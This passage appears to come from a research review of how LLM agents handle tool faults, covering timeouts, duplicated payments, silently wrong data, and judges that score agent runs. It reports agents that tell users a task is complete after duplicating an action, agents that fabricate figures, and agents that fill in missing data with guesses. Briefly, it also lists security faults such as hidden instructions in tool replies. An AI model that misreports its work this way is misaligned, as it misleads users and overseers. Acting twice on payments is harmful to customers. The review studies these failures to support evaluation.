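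One author checked the judge by labelling 100 trials by hand, without seeing its labels. The scheme at first had three categories: the agent didn't react, acknowledged the problem, or noticed it and explained it away. Agreement was poor (κ = 0.47), mostly because the judge chose the third category where the human chose the second. When Kraishan reduced the scheme to whether the agent treated the reply as a problem, the judge and the human agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, and κ rose to 0.69. Since κ is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of trials.

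That is good enough to establish a 30-point gap between two kinds of fault, but I would not use it to rank models that are only a few points apart.

 The score also depends on what an agent writes down, so one that noticed a problem and said nothing counts as having missed it.

### When two clean runs disagree

Kraishan's recovery score compares the records at the end of a faulted run with those at the end of a clean run:

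agreement = fields with the same value in both runs ÷ all fields in the clean run

An agent counts as recovered only if its agreement with the reference is exactly 1. The reference is the same model's own clean run rather than the benchmark's official solution, so a model isn't penalized for failing a task it can't do even without faults. However, agents vary so much that two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the standard version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning version of Qwen3.

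Comparing trials with a single clean run can make a harmless fault look harmful. After a timeout, 40.4% of trials failed to match the clean run, but about 37% of clean runs also fail to match each other. The timeout therefore accounts for at most a few percentage points, and chance could explain those. The same is true of renamed parameters and silently wrong values; only a missing tool clearly lowered the score.

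The comparison fails if even one field differs, even when both versions would satisfy the customer. An agent also counts as recovered if it makes the same mistake with and without the fault.

Some testers inject a fault only into tasks that the agent has already solved in a clean run. This excludes tasks the agent can't solve, but a single success can be luck. A task that the agent solves half the time has an even chance of being included, and the agent would then fail the next run half the time even without a fault. Replaying recorded tool replies, as *AgentCheck* does, removes variation in the tools, but the model's actions can still vary between runs. Testers can measure that variation only by repeating clean runs.

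### What a failure to notice proves

An agent may repeat a false tool reply to a customer because it ignored evidence that the reply was false or because it had no such evidence. He and colleagues built SSCBench to test whether the agent had that evidence.

In their airline example, the injector blocks the flight change but lets the tool report success. The agent can discover the failure by calling `get_reservation_details`, which still shows the old flight, but it may make that call before or after it misinforms the customer, or not at all.

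To tell these cases apart, He and colleagues locate two events in each transcript. The *first use* is the earliest message or tool call after the fault whose content depends on the affected fact. Telling the customer about the new flight is a use, but looking up the reservation isn't. The use can be correct, hedged or wrong. If the agent treats the false information as true, it has *relied* on the fault.

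The other event is the arrival of *contrary evidence*. To count, the evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply, concern the same booking and the same request, and be unaltered by the injector. It must also be enough to contradict the false claim, given what the agent already knows. A reservation lookup no longer qualifies, for example, if another update has changed the flight in the meantime. Evidence can arrive before the first use, only after it, or never.

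He and colleagues accept a test case only if they can show that an agent could have obtained contrary evidence in time through its normal tools. They selected 120 such cases, 30 for each of four faults. One fault is the blocked update. The other three move a return flight to an earlier date, change the recorded payment type, or swap an option on an item in a shop order. Five models completed 1,191 runs with faults, and the fault reached the agent in all but two. Each model was given faults only on tasks it had already solved without one.

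For the blocked update, the main analysis uses 141 runs, one for each combination of model and case. The models differed greatly in whether they saw the real reservation in time. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that He and colleagues report.

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
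| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

In 101 of the 141 runs (72%), the agent relied on the false success report. Contrary evidence arrived in time in 57 runs, and the agent still relied on the report in 17 of them (30%). A claim about ignored evidence should use the 30% rate, because the agents in the other 84 runs all relied on the report before seeing any contrary evidence.

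Most of the failures were therefore failures to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report every time and never looked for the real reservation in time, so the experiment can't show whether it would have ignored that reservation after seeing it. At least 13 of the 17 agents that did overlook evidence were running DeepSeek Flash, so that finding is largely about one model. It is debatable whether not checking is a fault. According to the tool's description, a success status means the change has gone through, and an agent that reads back every update makes many more calls, though the extra call seems worth making for a flight booking.

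Checking also depended on the interface. He and colleagues repeated 115 of the runs without a cue that had encouraged agents to read the reservation back. The number of agents that read it back fell from 61 to 18, and all 18 did so only after first using the false report. Reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models and the fault were the same, so changing the interface can be enough to make every run fail.

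In another comparison, the researchers changed the reservation lookup to agree with the false report. Agents then relied on the report in all 56 runs, up from 47, which suggests that the agents that had avoided the error did so because of what they read in the lookup.

With the other faults, agents often failed to use available evidence. When the injector moved a return flight to before the outbound one, the same reply contained the outbound date, but agents still relied on the false date in all 149 runs. They relied on the altered payment type in 89 of 150 runs, although the contradicting evidence was also available in time.

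Judging agents only by their final position would give a different result again. Of the 27 agents that saw the real reservation only after misinforming the customer, 26 no longer stood by the false claim at the end, whereas 14 of the 17 that had seen it beforehand still did. He and colleagues therefore separate *prevention* (avoiding the error), *revision* (withdrawing it later) and *repair* (undoing its effects). With a single recovery score, an agent can get credit for repair when it has only revised its claim, even if a traveller has already cancelled a hotel and needs help undoing that.

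### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these scores rely on language models as judges at some point, and how reliable the judges are depends heavily on what they are asked. Kaynar and colleagues first had judges sort runs by kind of behaviour, such as getting stuck in a loop or drifting from the goal. On 216 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same category only 67% of the time, with a κ of 0.58. When the same two models compared the agent's final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a κ of 0.91.

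Kaynar and colleagues sort their results into only three outcomes: a correct answer, a fabricated answer, and an honest failure. This separates an agent that admits it has no data from one that makes up a figure, which a plain success rate can't do. "Honest failure" also includes runs that produced no answer at all, so the name is too generous. Two models from the same company can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

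A judge that catches nearly every fault may be catching nothing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took 100 correct, scripted runs of a customer-support desk and made 300 faulty versions, each with one edit. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 flagged 99% of the faulty runs. It also flagged all 100 correct ones. Mohammadi recommends a score that exposes this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

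For the Llama judge, this was about −0.01. When Qwen2.5-14B saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it did no better on some faults, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, which leaves the reply unchanged. On the four kinds of fault that left no trace in the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs and exactly the same share of their clean originals.

With the full transcript and an instruction to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Discrimination fell to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, so the instruction mattered as well as the transcript. Even when told to check every step, the judge flagged only 18% of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies. Stronger judges may well do better, since these models are small and older and the runs are artificial,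 but including the clean originals is an easy safeguard with any judge.

Finding when an error happened is harder than finding the error itself. In 84 of 86 cases in the SSCBench study, three human reviewers agreed on the exact step at which an agent first relied on a fault. Seven automatic methods found that step in 0% to 51% of runs. A model judge found it in 34% of runs when given the transcript and the tools' descriptions, and in 49% when also given a description of the fault.

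The judges tended to report that an agent had relied on a fault when it had only encountered it. The judge with information about the fault gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent encountered the fault without relying on it, and it wrongly reported reliance in 16. It made this error in only 5 of 32 clean runs.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation* raises a further problem for anyone comparing agents.

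*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The paper recommends correcting a judge's scores only for agents covered by human checks, reporting a range for the others, and continuing to audit a random sample. Kraishan's 92 hand-checked trials average about 15 for each of six models, too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for all of them.

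The most accurate locator in the SSCBench study had this weakness. It detected 93% of cases of reliance when contrary evidence arrived before the first use, 90% when the evidence arrived later, and 9% when it never arrived. An agent like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which never read the reservation back in time, would look far safer when scored by this locator than when judged by a person who knew what was in the airline's records.

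## Timeouts and other explicit errors

A transient error that comes with a message is the easiest fault for an agent to deal with. The message tells the agent that the call failed, and making the same call again will usually work. Retrying also pays off quickly. Suppose each call fails with probability 0.2, independently of every other call. Without retries, a task that needs five calls succeeds with probability

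0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the agent can try each call up to three times, a call fails for good only when all three tries fail, so the probability of success becomes

(1 − 0.2³)⁵ = 0.992⁵ ≈ 0.96

Retrying adds little work, with an average of 1.24 tries per call. But the calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If a flight search is down for a minute, three tries within two seconds will all fail. Programs therefore often wait longer before each successive try.

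Recent models almost always recover in the simple case, where a request fails before the service has done anything. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office work such as billing customers and sending emails. In runs with such a timeout or server error, eight of the models, including gpt-6-astra and claude-opus-5.5, still completed the task at least 98% of the time. The ninth, mai-code-1.1-flash, completed it 93% of the time.

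### Scores near the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 15 models on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of mistakes. Most models' success ratios clustered near 1.0 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA, with no clear link to question difficulty.

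The faults were mild because a retry could clear any of them. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) 20% and network errors 15%. Truncated, malformed and empty replies made up the other 10%. The injector used the same recovery odds for all seven types and made a fresh random draw on each new call, so no tool failed permanently, and even a rate limit could clear a tenth of a second later.

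The injector's own retries made the test even easier. In the published pseudocode, they hide most faults from the agent, so only about 2.1% of calls return an error. On a task with five calls, an agent that gives up at the first error would see one in 1 − 0.979⁵, or about 10%, of its runs, and its ratio would be about 0.90. An agent that retried once would score about 0.998. The two agents would therefore differ by only ten points, or fewer than three of the 26 airline tasks.

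This could explain most of the ceiling. Rabanser and colleagues write that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. That may well be true of recent models, but Li's results are better evidence for it because the errors in Li's tests reached the model. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a limited range of disruptions.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench describes an agent by a *reliability surface*, *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), which is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed when the tester rewords the request to degree *ε* and injects faults at level *λ*. At *ε* = 0.1, the rewording swaps synonyms and date formats. At *ε* = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and includes corrections partway through. At *λ* = 0.2, the target fault rate is 17.5% of calls. Half of these faults are timeouts and temporary rate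 limits, and the rest are incomplete, outdated or reformatted data.

The main experiment used 20 tasks, three levels of rewording, two fault levels, two agent designs and two runs of each combination, for 480 episodes per model. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. Another 320 episodes compared individual kinds of fault, bringing the total to 1,280. With three levels of rewording and two fault levels, the measured "surface" for each agent has only six points.

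Of the two agent designs, ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion also makes the model reflect on its failures. At *λ* = 0.2, the ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors (81%) and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52 (67%), though Gupta gives no formal definition of a recovery. Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retrying explains the difference. But the result doesn't show that reflection hurts, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight even if the two designs were equally good, and more often if several errors came from the same task.

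The comparison of fault types has the same weakness. Agents ran 80 episodes with each type and succeeded in 79 with timeouts only, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, but the gap between rate limits and the mixture is two episodes. Some agents did abandon tasks after a rate-limit error instead of retrying, so the effect of rate limits deserves a larger test.

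The benchmark's headline result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, compares original requests with reworded ones and does not measure the effect of tool faults. Gupta's evidence on faults is mixed. One comparison shows a drop of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, but in the test of separate fault types, agents given a mixture of faults succeeded 96.25% of the time, almost the same as the 96.9% for the original requests.

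### The same error in a different place

Small open models often fail to retry at all, partly because of where the error message appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, began with 60 invented scenarios in which a read-only tool returns one of three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a transient error, correct the value after an error that names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of permission.

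Each error appeared in four forms. The error message either stayed in the tool's reply, where agent software normally puts it, or moved to a note attached to the user's request, with the failed call deleted from the conversation. Each version came with and without a sentence of advice on what to do next, for a total of 720 conversations per model.

When the error appeared in its usual place without advice, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98% of cases. When the error appeared in a note instead, the other five models nearly always responded correctly to transient errors and wrong values.

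But the note led Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after it had been refused permission. Even with "Do not call any tool again" added, the model stopped in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came as a new user message after the failed call.

A second experiment, on 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, therefore compared deleting the failed call with keeping it and adding the note as a new message. Keeping the call raised the share of correct responses by 3.9 percentage points among the seven smaller models and 5.3 among the six larger ones. Almost all of the gain came from two Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error 95% of the time with the usual form, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept.

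Woo and colleagues then built the better form into an inference engine, the program that runs a model, and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success on transient errors rose from 3% to 43%. The change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

The engine had to guess the kind of error from its wording. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Agent software that knew the exact kind of each injected fault did 17 to 19 points better than the engine, even though it left its advice in the tool's reply. Tool developers could probably help many agents by saying in the error message whether the error is temporary. Because the advice gives the model the answer, these gains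 show that models follow instructions about errors, not that they diagnose errors better. None of the 13 models is a leading proprietary one.

For transient errors, the advice included "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." This advice is harmless for a tool that looks up flights, but Woo and colleagues warn that it may not be for a tool that takes payments.

### When a timeout hides a finished action

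Suppose the airline agent is buying a ticket and the payment call times out. The request may never have reached the airline, the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go through in a minute. The agent sees the same timeout in every case. A retry completes the purchase if the request never arrived, but in the other two cases it may charge the customer twice.

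Some actions carry no such risk because they are *idempotent*, meaning that performing them several times has the same effect as performing them once. Moving a reservation to the six o'clock flight is idempotent, but charging a card $200 is not. A service can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies the intended action. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat.

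Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The agent software has to send the same key with every attempt. If it computed a new key in a later time window, the service would treat the retry as a new request. For services without keys, Mansoor and colleagues retry only after checking that the action has not yet succeeded, but duplicates can still occur during a brief interval.

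*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if and only if the original key still protects the action or the agent can be certain from its evidence that the first attempt has ended without any effect. An empty lookup doesn't provide that certainty, because the request may still be running or the lookup may be out of date. An unprotected retry is safe if the request never ran, but it creates a duplicate in either of those cases. An agent that retries anyway has made a bad decision even if no duplicate results, and a score based only on the final records would not detect this.

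### How often agents act twice

Unlike most fault injectors, Li's test environment, Limbo, can complete an agent's request and lose the reply, complete the request later, or deliver it twice. It records every action that took effect and counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it. The whole study covers 25,930 episodes. The table shows how often each model duplicated an action, both when a lookup could reveal what had happened and when the original request did not complete until 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it.

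| Model | Lookup could reveal the outcome | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 0% | 25% |
| gpt-6-sol | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 1% | 65% |
| claude-opus-5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 14% | 59% |
| grok-4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| mai-code-1.1-flash | 43% | 70% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 21% | 71% |
| gpt-4.1 | 83% | 84% |

The strongest models check before they retry, so they do well when a lookup can show whether the request went through. But checking fails when the request is still on its way. The lookup finds nothing, the agent sends the request again, and then the original arrives. The ranking in the right-hand column is uncertain, with 95% intervals of 13% to 42% for gpt-6-astra and 51% to 82% for claude-opus-5.5. The percentages also apply only when a request is delayed in this way, and Li has no data on how often that happens in practice.

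Better reasoning can't fully solve this problem, as Li proves. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when the original request never ran. To do so, it must send a second request by *T*. If the original request is merely slow, and its effect becomes visible only after *T*, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen up to *T* if the request had never run. It therefore sends the second request, and the action happens twice. An agent can avoid this only by sometimes leaving the task unfinished, by knowing the longest possible delay, or by using a key.

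Waiting before a retry prevents duplicates only if the wait is long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using lookups that take a few minutes to show new records, and they counted that delay from the error instead of from when the original request completed, which was later. When Li made the agent software wait 120 seconds and then check, 99% of runs performed each action exactly once. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs did so with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

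An outdated lookup can lead to more duplicates than no lookup. For the top six models in the table, the duplicate rate was 31% when lookups lagged behind the records and 28% when they were up to date. With no lookup, the rate was 13%, because the agents asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

Automatic retries do damage here, even though they look attractive in the arithmetic. Li added a common kind of retry to the agent software, which repeated failed calls up to three times without telling the model. Across four models, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a confirmation was lost, the software repeated the action before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

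Idempotency keys help far more. When every action that needed a key accepted one, the four models attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two retries in which the agent made up a new key.

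Agents do not always choose the right key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, a valid key and a useless one. The model recovered with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. The test had only four simulated software tasks, but it gives a good reason to let the agent software manage the keys.

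Users would rarely learn of a duplicate from the agent. Li's main experiment had 1,279 runs with a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as complete. Li's instructions ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate for six models rose from 12% to 22% when a lookup could show whether the request had gone through, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still on its way. Ordinary users seldom add such a sentence, so the table probably understates the duplicate rate in everyday use.

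### Why idempotent tools were not enough

In the November 2026 study *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu injected ten kinds of fault into agent software:

- an invalid or expired permission;
- a crash after the software had recorded its intention to act;
- a crash just before the action;
- a crash just after the action;
- a lost or delayed reply;
- a failure to save evidence of the action;
- a failure to record that the action was complete;
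- a pause or forced stop;
- a repeated request;
- tampering with the evidence.

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, more than half of them without faults. The fullest version of the software kept a permanent ledger of intended and completed actions, gave each action a fixed identity, used a target system that recognised repeats, and checked that system's records after a failure.

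When replies got lost or arrived late, each of three simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never did. The simpler versions added a duplicate alert in all 32 alert trials and wrote a support ticket twice in all 34 ticket trials. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target system accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state. Writing the same ticket twice may leave it looking the same, so some of the 66 repeats may be harmless.

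Xu then removed parts of the full version. When the software did not check the target's records, lost and delayed replies had the same result as crashes. There were no duplicates, but the software could not determine whether the action had happened. It completed none of the 100 Linux trials, whereas the full version completed all 100. Without the ledger, there were again no duplicates, but in all 170 relevant trials the action had taken effect and the software had no record of finishing it. Successful recoveries fell from all 300 to 200.

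Idempotency was not enough because it prevents a second effect but doesn't show whether the first one occurred. Without knowing that, a support agent can't honestly tell a customer that the ticket is updated, and if the action never took place, the work remains undone. The software has to check the target's records or send the request again to find out.

Li proves that sending the same request with the same key until the service confirms it is enough to perform the action exactly once, if the service honours keys properly. This is consistent with Xu's result because, with the check removed, Xu's software marked an unfinished action as ambiguous and did not resend it, so it never used the protection that the target offered. Xu's result therefore partly reflects that design, and an idempotent tool combined with persistent retries could have recovered.

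The full version also handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, and Xu could not determine how much each safeguard contributed to the slowdown. The full version marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

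## Wrong results that arrive without an error

When a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, the agent has to notice the problem itself. It can compare the result with the task, with earlier results or with what it already knows. Whether this works depends on the wrong value. Suppose a car has a 50-litre tank and a faulty tool reports 40% more fuel than there is. If 40 litres are left, the tool reports 56, which an agent that knows the tank's size can tell is impossible. If 20 litres are left, the tool reports 28, which is plausible, so no agent could catch the error without a second source.

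Real tools return wrong results. Of the 13,824 failure reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected from real MCP servers, 13.7% described incorrect output. The true share may well be higher, because people can't report wrong results they don't notice.

### From a faulty calculator to whole tasks

In an early experiment on silent faults, recounted by Kraishan, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator. It also tested models that plan physical actions. The models often accepted wrong outputs, though a short disclaimer helped them catch more. A calculator is a fairly easy case because a model can estimate the answer itself. The task was also easier because the models were asked to accept or reject a single output, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to think of checking without being asked.

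Kraishan tested agents in that harder position. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with small simulated environments such as a file system, a share-trading service, a travel agency and a car's controls. A typical task has five user requests, and the agent may make up to 15 tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 and five DeepSeek and Qwen3 models each ran every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, for a total of 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials, all with Claude Haiku 4.5, tested an extra instruction to check results. The table covers all 1,920 trials except those in which the planned fault never occurred.

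| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Records matched a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silently wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit faults overall. They noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at almost identical rates, although a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed parameter for a corrected request. All three faults produce an error message. When there was no error message, agents noticed 58.8% of the faults. Timing can't explain the gap between timeouts and wrong values, because both occurred at a median of step 2.

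Part of the 58.8% is false alarms. If these are as common in trials with a fault as in those without one, the share of silent faults that agents really caught is

(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

The same correction for explicit faults gives 0.88. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rate comes from calls in the middle of clean runs, while the faults often came earlier.

Agents can't be blamed for every silent fault they missed, because Kraishan's injector altered values without checking whether the agent had any way to tell. Some of the results were like the 56 litres and others like the 28. This may be one reason detection of silent faults varied so much between tasks, with a 95% interval of 46% to 71%, compared with 88% to 94% for explicit faults. But in some trials, the wrong value contradicted something already established in the conversation, and the agent explained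 the contradiction away.

Only a missing tool clearly lowered the share of runs that ended with the right records. That share was 60.4% for silently wrong values, but they may still do harm, because this score doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 22.2% of silent faults, the highest rate for any fault. They nearly always changed the inputs between calls, and made three identical calls in only 0.8% of cases.

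### Faults that common sense can catch

Zhu and colleagues removed much of the doubt about whether agents could have noticed. To create the silent faults in ToolMaze, they gave a language model each tool's correct reply and told it to corrupt the reply in a way that common sense or basic logic could detect without any outside check. It had nine kinds of corruption to work with:

- a physical impossibility, such as a stock of −5 items;
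- internal details that a user should never see, such as a database query;
- data about something else, such as Tokyo's weather instead of Beijing's;
- totals that don't match the items;
- fields that contradict each other;
- a missing field that the task needs;
- a breach of business logic, such as a confirmed booking with no booking number;
- impossible dates, such as an update made before the record existed;
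- a false fact, such as the wrong time zone for Beijing.

The model also had to change the values that later tools would use, so an agent could not simply ignore the damage.

Nine models attempted the 400 tasks without faults and in each of the four fault modes. With ordinary instructions, at least eight of them completed 12% or less of the tasks under either kind of silent fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without a fault and about 6% with a silent fault.

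Zhu and colleagues also gave the agents longer instructions, which warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data. The average recovery rates in this table come from the runs with that warning.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report an average gap of 37 percentage points between explicit and silent faults. The gap is 54 points for transient faults and 21 for permanent ones. It is smaller for permanent faults because agents recovered from so few of the explicit errors that recovery from silent ones could not be much lower. Transient faults make the better comparison because one more call to the same tool returns the correct data, whether the fault is explicit or silent. Most of the 54 points therefore probably come from agents that did not notice the problem, or noticed it and did not act, even though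 they already had a warning.

The score does not distinguish between those two failures. An agent that notices the time zone given for Beijing is wrong and uses the right one from memory would also get no credit. In one published case, the agent recognised that the data was corrupt but still passed it to the next tool.

### Missing records and old figures

In the OccuBench tests by Hu and colleagues, the gap is much smaller. Nine models worked on 382 professional tasks. On average, they completed 67.5% without faults, 62.6% with explicit errors, 53.4% with silent faults (incomplete or outdated data with no error), and 54.4% with a mixture of both fault types. All nine did worse with silent faults than with explicit ones, by between about 4 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and about 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

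The gap is smaller partly because the two benchmarks measure different things. OccuBench's score covers every task, including any in which the fault did no harm. A task takes about 16 tool calls on average, and by default the faults affect only four of them. ToolMaze instead damages values that the next step needs.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent faults alone are harder than a mixture, but their evidence for this is weak. The average scores differ by one point, and five of the nine models did worse with the mixture. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10 and 8 points lower with silent faults alone, and without those two models the mixture is slightly harder on average.

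One OccuBench task shows that an agent can detect a silent fault and still reach a wrong result. The agent has to decide whether a block of flats earns enough to cover its debt payments at least 1.20 times. One tool gives the number of flats as 15, but another returns records for only two of them. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the mismatch, requested the records again and got all 15. It calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 also requested the records again, but the fault was still active and the tool returned the same two. Kimi then extrapolated from those two flats to the other 13, calculated a ratio of 1.72 and passed a property that should have failed.

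A test that scored only detection would have passed both agents, because both noticed the missing records. Both also retried once, so the first difference between them was luck. Kimi then made the mistake of filling the gap with an assumption instead of trying a third time or reporting that the data was incomplete.

*AgentCheck* tests twelve kinds of fault in three families, with ten cases of each kind:

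- **Tool errors:** timeouts, server errors, refusals of permission and changed field names.
- **Bad data:** out-of-date values, contradictory results, answers to a different question and empty results.
- **Security faults:** hidden instructions in a reply, hidden instructions in a tool's description, planted false claims and requests to send out private data.

The four faults in the bad-data family come without an error code. The five agent configurations passed 92% of the tool-error cases but 47.5% of the bad-data cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29 of the 40 bad-data cases, the two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 19 each, GPT-4.1 mini passed 15, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 13.

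Empty results had the lowest average, with 4.2 passes out of 10. To pass, an agent has to treat an empty reply as missing data, not as proof that nothing exists. In the airline example, a passing agent tells the customer that the search returned nothing, rather than that there are no later flights.

Old data can be easier to catch if the reply includes a date. One task asks for India's current population and says that the user needs the most recent figure. The injector replaces a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, and the reply gives the year. Both Gemini agents and the Llama agent presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure. The three agents that failed could have caught the error just by comparing the year in the reply with the request for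 a current figure.

Automatic retries work well for timeouts but do little here, as one would expect, because the software has no error to react to. When the Llama agent's software retried failed calls, its passes on timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to all 10. Its passes fell from 4 to 3 on out-of-date values and from 3 to 2 on answers to the wrong question. Changes of one or two cases mean little, though, since the same agent passed 8 server-error cases in the main comparison and 5 in the baseline for the retry test.

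### When the agent already knows the answer

An agent can catch a false tool result if it can work out the right answer without the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often agents do this. They gave 14 models three tools and corrupted the tools' results. The models answered 418 factual questions with a web search, summarised papers and novels with the help of a second model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a program that runs code.

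The *adoption rate* is how often the false content ends up in the agent's final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages for all 14 models.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
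| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Second model | One main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Second model | A false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Numbers wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

It is debatable how many of the wrong answers given after a corrupted search count as mistakes by the agent. The researchers rewrote every relevant search result to support the same false answer, so the agent's memory was the only evidence against it. For a question such as who holds an office today, an agent should usually trust a search over its memory, because even a correct memory can't be confirmed as current without a search. That reason is much weaker for facts that never change. All 14 models had the correct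 answer in memory for the first animal to orbit the Earth, Laika, yet several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search.

The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because the models could do the sums. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89% of the problems without a tool, but it adopted the smaller errors on 59% of the problems it had been able to solve. GPT-5.4 nano did so on 60%, Gemini 3.7 Flash on only 7% and Muse Glimmer 30B on 5%. Running the code again does not reveal the fault, because the tool always multiplies numbers by the same wrong factor. But an agent could expose it by asking for a sum whose answer it already knows, such as 2 + 2.

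Whether a model adopts a wrong number seems to depend heavily on how it receives the number. In arithmetic tasks, six of the models adopted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. In web search, where the models were less able to check the numbers, the two rates were almost equal. However, the tool version of the arithmetic task also instructs the model to use the tool, so some agents may have reported its output because they took that to be the task.

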